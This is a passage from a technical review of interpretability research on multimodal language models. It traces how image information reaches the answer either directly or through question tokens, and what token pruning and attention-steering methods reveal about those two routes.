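*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that the deep layers favour visual content and suppress sound, and that blocking the visual content there restores the use of sound. Suharitdamrong and colleagues instead suggest that apparent integration in deep layers may only be attention to sinks. Both could be correct, since removing a sink leaves more attention for the audio tokens even if the sink held nothing useful. The tasks also differ, because the study that found suppression of sound examined descriptions, including cases where sound and picture conflict.

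### With several clips, the question text can lose its role

The route changed when Suharitdamrong and colleagues mixed separate pictures and sound clips with text. In one version of the task, the model sees four pictures of instruments and has to choose the one that matches a sound. The input has this order:

1. The four pictures
2. The text of the question
3. The sound
4. The four option letters

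The knockouts showed no flow of information from the pictures to the question text, even though the text comes after the pictures and could have received their content. The pictures' content reached the answer position along two parallel paths. One went through the sound tokens, which also received information from the question text. The other went through the option letters, with the correct letter drawing mostly on the matching picture. Hiding the correct letter from the answer position lowered the probability of the right answer, and hiding the wrong letters raised it.

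A token that comes after the image can therefore carry image content, but it won't necessarily do so. A plausible reason is that the model can't begin the comparison until it receives the sound. This analysis covered only the most common order in the dataset. Moving the sound before the question text would show whether the question tokens then take over the sound's role.

The two routes no longer describe the flow of information well in the reverse task, where the model has to match one picture to four sounds and the picture comes last. The picture's tokens then carry content from the sounds as well as their own. If knocking out the link from the picture to the answer position hurt performance, that would look like evidence for the direct route, even though part of what the link carries came from the sounds.

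### Earlier questions change where the model looks

Adding questions about the same picture changes the route in a different way. Guo and colleagues used knockouts to show that earlier questions pass on useful information from the image. They also compared 22 models' answers to each question when it was asked alone and in a group of up to 16. Grouping corrected 15.4% to 29.8% of the errors, depending on the model. It also made some correct answers wrong, ranging from 4.7% of them in strong models to 30.8% in weak ones.

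Some of these corrections don't depend on the picture. The models corrected 22.3% of their errors after earlier questions about the same image, 15.7% after text-only tasks of the same length, such as arithmetic, and 13.7% after questions about a different image. Only the difference of 6.6 to 8.6 percentage points suggests an effect of shared visual content. The gain was similar (20.9% against 15.0%) when the current question was about an object that didn't overlap with any earlier one.

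Blocking earlier questions from the image at the most sensitive depth removed 13.8% to 33.8% of the corrected answers, depending on the model, but at most 6.3% of the answers that were right both alone and in the group. This comparison is a bit unfair, because an answer that changes with the prompt is probably easier to disrupt with any intervention. The same block in deep layers is a better control, and it removed at most 5.0% of the corrected answers.

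In all 14 models where this could be measured, the last token of the current question put more of its image attention on the relevant object when other questions came first. The increase ranged from 1% to 55%, relative to random areas of the same size. If earlier questions affect later ones mainly by directing attention in this way, a restoration score based on the answer word could miss the effect.

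Some of the harm comes later, while the model is answering. The first question's hidden states can't depend on the questions after it, but the position that produces its answer can attend to all of them. Across the 14 models, grouping turned 127 of 1,384 answers to the first question from right to wrong. Hiding the other questions during answering reduced this to 61. Guo and colleagues built on this with a method that lets the questions share information but hides the others from each answer. It raised overall accuracy from 60.2% to 62.0%, slightly below the 62.8% for questions asked alone.

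### The answer position moves with every word

Suppose a model answers the question about the blinds with a full sentence, "The blinds are down." It predicts "The" at the final colon. "The" then joins the input and becomes the last position, where the model predicts the next word:

| Word to predict | Answer position | Main information needed |
|---|---|---|
| The | Final colon | How such a reply begins |
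| blinds | "The" | What the question is about |
| are | "blinds" | Grammar |
| down | "are" | What the photograph shows |

Each new answer position starts from the vector of the word just produced and has its own attention weights in every layer. It can also attend to earlier words of the reply, which can hold image information just as question tokens can. Image information can therefore take different routes to different words in the same reply.

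Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave a model a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. They asked it to name the fruit and then answer the puzzle, in two sentences with fixed wording. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number given as its answer. Asking for the two answers in the opposite order reversed the order of the peaks.

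They then blocked attention at particular moments in the reply. The table shows how often the models named the fruit correctly, in per cent:

| What was hidden, and when | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Image from the answer position, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Image from all later tokens, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
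| Image from all later tokens, at "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The second row cuts only the direct route, and every model lost at least 18 points. The third row closes all routes, so in the two 7B models the difference between these rows shows what other tokens could still supply. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B that was

(33.4 − 15.0) / (64.9 − 15.0) = 18.4 / 49.9 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the benefit of having the image. The same calculation gives 49% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Those other tokens include the question, the template tokens and the opening of the reply.

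This calculation doesn't work for the smaller models. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B did much worse when only the answer position lost access to the image than when every later token did. Loss of information alone can't explain this. The model often named something from the puzzle, such as "money", or denied that there was a fruit. The remaining accuracy in the third row is also partly an artefact. Some replies guessed a common fruit, such as an apple, and some Qwen replies recovered once the block ended, first denying that the picture showed oranges and then describing a close-up of oranges.

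The last row shows that the model can produce the opening words without the image, as long as the image is available when it names the fruit. The transition between the two sentences depends on the instruction. When Gupta and colleagues hid the instruction at that point, the share of replies that answered the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 84.2% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This drop could occur even if the instruction tokens carried no visual information.

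### Captions and written reasoning

Measuring a route over a whole caption requires a different formula from the one for single words. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, multiply the probabilities of all L tokens in the reply and take the L-th root:

average probability = (p1 × p2 × … × pL)^(1/L)

They then compute the relative change in this average when they block a link. Without the root, every link would look vital in long replies. If each of 125 tokens lost 5% of its probability, the product of the probabilities would fall by 99.8%, but the average would fall by only 5%.

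The average has the opposite weakness. Suppose a knockout lowers one word in a ten-token caption from 0.8 to 0.1 and leaves the other nine alone. The average falls by only

1 − (0.1 / 0.8)^(1/10) ≈ 0.19

or 19%, although the caption has lost the one word that mattered.

Saporita and colleagues applied the formula to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-Vision-11B. In captions, blocking the answer position from the image substantially lowered the average probability in all three. The drop came in layers after those where the other text tokens take up image content. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct reading for short answers in one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the difference between the two results must come from the task or the measurement, not the model. The caption result also fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that descriptions lose detail when their words are blocked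 from the image.

The direct link also mattered for questions about writing in photographs, even though the answers are short. Reading a sign requires fine detail, as does giving an object's coordinates in the RefCOCO test.

The results also varied by word. In LLaVA's captions, stopping the earlier text tokens from reading the image lowered the probability of "near" by 55% and "another" by 70%, but "of" by only 2% and "food" by 1%. Saporita and colleagues attribute the small drop for "food" to stock phrases such as "a plate of food". But the answer position could still read the image in this test, so a small drop could also mean that the model took the word directly from the image.

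For questions about charts, the models write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers gave each model the reasoning it had written and measured only the final answer. Blocking the text tokens' access to the image had much less effect here, and almost none in Qwen and Llama. Once the model has written down a value from the chart, later positions can use it as ordinary text, without any image content in their hidden states.

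The same shift appears in descriptions of videos. Kim, Kim and Han measured the links at successive verbs in replies such as "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". The first verb depended more on the route through the question, and later verbs depended increasingly on the words already written. Part of this increase is expected, because the model has more words to attend to as the reply gets longer.

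None of these results fully separates the question from the reply. Saporita and colleagues group all text before the answer position together, so an effect of that group could come from question tokens, template tokens or earlier words of the caption.

### When the image stays outside the sequence

Llama 3.2-Vision keeps the image vectors outside its token sequence. Every text position can attend to them in cross-attention layers, which are placed at fixed intervals, so image content can enter only at those depths. Both routes still exist, because the answer position can get image content directly through these layers or from text tokens that have used them.

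Saporita and colleagues found that text tokens begin to take up image information in the first cross-attention layers, in a single stage rather than the two seen in LLaVA. In captions, the answer position also receives information directly from the image, including through the later part of the model. So the mixture of routes doesn't depend on placing image and text in one sequence.

### A single token as the gate

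Models trained on images from the start can differ more fundamentally. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with models built on existing language models, including LLaVA-OneVision. Chameleon and Emu3 learned from images and text together and can generate both. They convert a picture into codes from a fixed list, which describe small areas and carry little meaning by themselves.

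In Chameleon and Emu3, much of what the text needs from the picture passes through the marker that ends the image. This marker is a template token, so it belongs to neither of the two routes. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on COCO captions when the researchers hid either this marker or all the image tokens from the text:

| Model | Test | Nothing hidden | Marker hidden | Image tokens hidden |
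|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, hiding one marker token hurt performance more than hiding the entire image. The same was true of Emu3 when it wrote captions, but when it answered questions, hiding the image hurt more. This is possibly because the marker comes before the question and so can't select content for it. The marker may summarize the image well enough for a caption but lack details that some questions require.

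The exact scores partly reflect broken replies. Two of the other models, Pixtral and VILA-U, still scored 0.37 and 0.39 on the questions with all image tokens hidden, so LLaVA-OneVision's zero can't be due only to missing information. Chameleon's 0.25 is also lower, which suggests that hiding the marker may disturb the model in other ways.

Patching avoids this problem. Serra and colleagues gave the models pictures of animals with the unfinished sentence "This animal is a" and replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal. The image tokens still came from the original picture. At the most effective layers, the replacement made the other animal a more likely answer than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

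The content could go from the marker straight to the answer position, or it could pass through the question tokens first. The knockouts can't distinguish these routes because they hid the marker from all text tokens at once.

It is also unclear which part of the design creates the gate. Generating images isn't enough, because Janus and VILA-U, which were built on language models already trained on text, also generate images and have no such gate. Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch and both use low-level image codes, so either feature or the combination could be responsible.

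Further training can remove the gate. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 more examples with the marker hidden. After this training, hiding the marker did little harm, and performance with everything visible stayed about the same. Ordinary training on the same examples left the gate in place. Evidently the image tokens could already supply the content, but the models had learned to take it from the marker.

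## What happens when image tokens are dropped partway or given more attention?

If image information has reached the text tokens by some layer, deleting the image tokens after that layer should reduce accuracy only slightly. If the information needed for a question reaches the answer through the question tokens, changing how the answer position attends to the image tokens should make little difference. Researchers have tried both, mostly to make models faster or more accurate, and their results also test the two routes in practice.

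### Deleting every image token from one layer onward

Zhang and colleagues deleted the image tokens from the last 5, 10, 15, and so on up to 35 of the 40 layers in LLaVA-v1.6-13B. When they deleted them from the last 20 layers, accuracy on their six question types stayed the same and the model took about 40% less time.

Deleting the image tokens after a chosen layer blocks more than the usual knockouts do, because the question tokens, the template tokens and the answer position all lose access to the image at once. None of them can then pick up image content that another missed. If the score doesn't change, the text positions already hold all the image content the answer needs. We can't tell from this which positions hold it, because deletion preserves both the content in the question tokens and the content that the answer position has already read directly from the image tokens.

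How early image tokens can be deleted depends on the questions. When Fan and colleagues deleted all image tokens from layer 20 onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, its GQA score fell from 61.95 to 59.13. When they deleted them from layer 26 onward, the score was 61.91. Relative to its depth, this model needed the image tokens until a later layer than Zhang and colleagues' model did. The models differ, but Zhang and colleagues had also selected questions that LLaVA handles well.

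Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, call the layer after which the image tokens can all go the "information horizon". To find it, they measure how much a single image token still contributes at a given layer:

information in a token = P(correct answer, only this image token left) − P(correct answer, no image tokens left)

When the average over all image tokens is close to zero, deleting them should do no harm, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B it didn't. The horizon was much later for questions that require reading:

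| Model | Layers in the model | Horizon, general questions | Horizon, reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | about 20 | about 27 |

So Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses its image tokens until almost its last layer when it reads text. This fits Saporita and colleagues' finding that the direct link from the image tokens to the answer matters for reading text in photographs.

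The model also uses the image for longer when it writes longer answers. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the prompt normally and then removed the image from its stored states, so that only the later words of the reply lost access to it. The score fell from 62.0 to 61.7 on GQA, where answers are a word or two long, and from 31.2 to 26.1 on MM-Vet, where they are longer.

### Keeping only the useful tokens

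Deleting tokens only in the late layers saves limited time, so most methods start earlier and keep some of them. Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025), make two cuts. At layer 2 they drop the half of the image tokens that the instruction attends to least. At layer 8 they drop three quarters of the rest, this time according to attention among the image tokens themselves. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 576 tokens become 288 and then 72. If the cost of a layer were proportional to the number of image tokens, the remaining cost would be

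(2 × 576 + 6 × 288 + 24 × 72) / (32 × 576) = 0.25

or 25%. Yin and colleagues report 24%, since the cost of attention falls faster than the number of tokens. For captions and open-ended answers they delay the second cut to layer 15, which leaves 34% of the cost.

No score fell by more than 0.8 points across four models and six question-answering benchmarks, and many rose slightly. The largest drop was on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture.

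VisiPruner, Fan and colleagues' method, gives the early layers a single image token to absorb spare attention and otherwise keeps the text from reading the image there. In each later layer, it hides one image token at a time and checks how much the attention output at the answer position changes. Once hiding a token noticeably changes this output, the method keeps only the influential tokens, an average of 10.3 out of 576. It deletes these too once they have had no measurable effect for two layers in a row, at layer 23.9 on average.

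This cuts LLaVA-1.5-7B's total computation by 53.9%, at some cost in accuracy:

| Score, all tokens → pruned | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 60.3 | 58.2 → 55.2 | 85.9 → 84.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 61.3 | 61.3 → 59.1 | 85.9 → 84.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.6 → 58.8 | 79.1 → 77.7 | 90.6 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.4 → 62.2 | 76.9 → 74.4 | 87.9 → 87.8 |

The two methods are based on contradictory explanations. Yin and colleagues think that most image content moves into the instruction tokens within the first few layers, but Fan and colleagues reject this. Both methods work, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

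Other results favour Fan and colleagues' explanation. When Yin and colleagues used a different criterion to choose which tokens to drop at layer 2, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 67.9% to 62.4%. If most of the content had already left the image tokens, it should hardly matter which half is dropped. VisiPruner shuts off nearly all early reading, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B loses less than two points on GQA. Yin and colleagues' method works well, but their explanation of why it works seems to be mistaken.

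Fan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which ten image tokens to keep at layer 16. Keeping the ten that the answer position attended to most gave a score of 60.3 on GQA, compared with 58.0 for the ten that the instruction tokens attended to most. This difference would be expected if the answer position still receives information from the image tokens at that depth, but it is weak evidence because the instruction tokens may have received the image information they needed in earlier layers.

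### One compressed image for several questions

Kaduri and colleagues drop image tokens to reduce computation when a user asks several questions about one picture. InternVL2-76B processes the image once, with the request "describe the image". They then keep the stored states of the request and, in each layer, the 5% of image tokens that receive the most attention. The model answers every new question using only this compressed context.

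On MME, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 84.83% to 81.46%, which is 96% of the original. But guessing gives 50%, so the share of the benefit over guessing that survived was

(81.46 − 50) / (84.83 − 50) ≈ 0.90

Kaduri and colleagues describe the compressed context as 20 times smaller, but their results table lists 201 tokens compared with 1,695, which is about eight times smaller.

The request and the selected image tokens seem to hold partly different content. Accuracy was 61% with the request alone, 62.40% with the selected 2% of image tokens alone, and 77.16% with both. The compressed context also holds more than a caption does, since GPT-4 got 73.21% of the same questions right when it answered from the model's written description.

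Some categories lost more than the average. Scores fell from 80.00% to 68.33% on questions about position and from 90.35% to 78.94% on questions about landmarks, but surprisingly rose from 67.50% to 77.50% on questions about text. This rise is weak evidence that compression helps a model read, because the scores in this category are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 questions and a gain of only four. A yes/no question about text can also name the word to check, which is easier than reading it out.

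### Why text and small details are hard

*QCPruner* (2026) suggests that text and chart benchmarks are sensitive to deleting image tokens because the evidence sits in small regions of the image. A year on a sign may cover only two or three patches, while a sofa covers dozens and leaves traces in the patches around it. The rest of the scene also rarely helps a model guess a number.

*How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) gives the example of a banner advertising a 1999 Mercury. The model gave the right year with all 768 image tokens, but with five of nine pruning methods it answered 2009, 2010 or 2011. Those years are all plausible, so a user would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

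*When Text Matters* (2026) measured the losses after removing 70% of the image tokens. FastV is a common method that drops the tokens with the least attention after an early layer, and the last column is the paper's own method, which aims to protect text:

| Test | All tokens | FastV | Text-protecting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.48 | 43.60 | 78.24 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 81.19 | 42.53 | 70.16 |
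| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 82.95 | 74.54 | 81.53 |
| Exam questions (MMMU) | 51.67 | 49.44 | 51.44 |
| Captions (NoCaps) | 63.54 | 63.11 | 63.77 |

FastV cuts the model's score on charts by about half and lowers its score on captions by almost nothing. Much of the loss comes from dropping the wrong tokens, since another method drops just as many and lowers the score far less.

Yin and colleagues saw no loss on TextVQA, but their test may have been too easy. Some evaluations use separate software to read the words in the picture and add them to the prompt. *SwiftVLM* (2026) leaves these words out to test vision better. Yin and colleagues' prompts probably included them, because their starting score for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 58.2, about ten points above the 47.8 that another study reports for the same model.

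Locating objects is also hard after pruning. *Bifocal* (2026) tested ten pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that methods with almost no loss on general questions did much worse, or failed completely, on fine-grained tasks. In *RoRA* (2026), FastV kept only 35.44% of the unpruned performance on the RefCOCO family of tests with 144 tokens left. Protecting the tokens of the object being asked about raised this to 74.44% with the same number of tokens. Some methods also discard the original positions of the remaining tokens, and *SwiftVLM* attributes part of the loss to this.

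These failures agree with the finding in *Nüwa* that LLaVA needs the direct link from the image tokens to the answer in layers 8 to 15 to locate objects. If a method drops the object's tokens before those layers, their information can't reach the answer through that link.

Transcribing a whole page with fewer image tokens is harder still, because nearly every part of the image matters to some word of the output. *RTPrune* (2026) removed the least-attended 25% of image tokens from DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes documents. Removing them in any of the first nine layers seriously reduced accuracy. Results were good only when the tokens were removed in the last three layers, where removing them saves hardly any time.

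### Hiding distracting patches from the text

Deletion sometimes improves answers, which suggests that some image tokens mislead the model. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, a different group from the one that built LLaVA, use this to raise accuracy without any training. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model for one step and record, for each image token in each layer, the largest attention weight that any text token gives it.
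2. Compute how evenly this attention is spread over the layers. Tokens that show the relevant object tend to receive it in a few layers, and background tokens more evenly.
3. Try hiding 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, starting with the most evenly attended, and choose the share that changes the overall distribution of attention the most.
4. Block all text tokens from attending to the hidden image tokens, and run the model again.

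The measure in step 2 is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(l) × ln p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of a token's recorded attention that falls in layer l. With four layers, a token with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94, while one with 0.25 in every layer has 1.39. The method would hide the second token first. Other image tokens can still attend to it, so its content isn't entirely lost.

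The extra cost is about the time needed to produce one more token, and both tested models improved:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small details (V*) | 42.4 → 50.3 | 78.5 → 84.8 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 55.6 → 60.5 | 68.5 → 74.5 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 47.8 → 49.9 | 84.9 → 86.0 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 47.0 → 50.1 | 87.1 → 89.5 |

Liu and colleagues also tried hiding the same share of tokens at random on three tests. This didn't help LLaVA, apart from a 0.1-point gain on RealWorldQA, so it matters which tokens are hidden.

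In a separate experiment, the researchers tried all nine shares on each picture and counted the answer as right if any share produced the right one. LLaVA scored 61.6 on RealWorldQA and 50.3 on CountBench this way, only slightly above the method's 60.5 and 50.1, although the method has no access to the right answers. That experiment ranked the tokens by average attention instead of entropy, so its scores aren't a strict upper limit for the method.

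We can't tell from this method which route matters, because it hides the distracting patches from the question tokens, the template tokens and the answer position alike.

### Changing the answer position's attention

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present AdaptVis, a method that adjusts attention to the image according to the model's confidence. It sharpens attention on the most relevant parts of the image when the model is confident and spreads attention more widely when the model is less confident. They report gains of up to 50 percentage points on WhatsUp and VSR, two benchmarks of spatial relations.

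Salazar and colleagues object that methods that change the answer position's attention to the image, including this one, affect only the direct route. The models they studied mostly used the question route for spatial relations, so they expect more benefit from changing the information that passes from the image to the question tokens, or from the question tokens to the answer position.

Even as a best case, a gain of 50 points seems hard to reconcile with this. But Salazar and colleagues patched only pairs of pictures that the model had answered correctly, while a method can gain accuracy only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The model may make little use of the direct route on questions it answers correctly, and the route may still help on the others.

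Suppose the answer position gives question tokens three times the weight of image tokens, and the question tokens lean slightly towards the wrong answer:

1 × (+1) + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5

The total is negative, so the model gets the answer wrong. Doubling the weight of the image tokens corrects it:

2 × (+1) + 3 × (−0.5) = +0.5

The intervention works by making the model rely more on the direct route, which it normally uses little. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the model normally answers spatial questions this way, just as successfully deleting tokens doesn't show that the model normally ignores them.

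Reducing direct attention can also help. InternVL3.5-4B, for example, located objects better when the direct link was cut. Whether more direct attention helps seems to depend on which source is wrong, so a method that always increases it will sometimes amplify the error.

Some interventions don't target a particular route. For example, Cui and colleagues gave the image tokens stronger position information, which could help through either route. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that emphasising the few attention heads that specialise in spatial tasks raised accuracy and disabling them lowered it. Salazar and colleagues have so far only suggested working on the question route itself.
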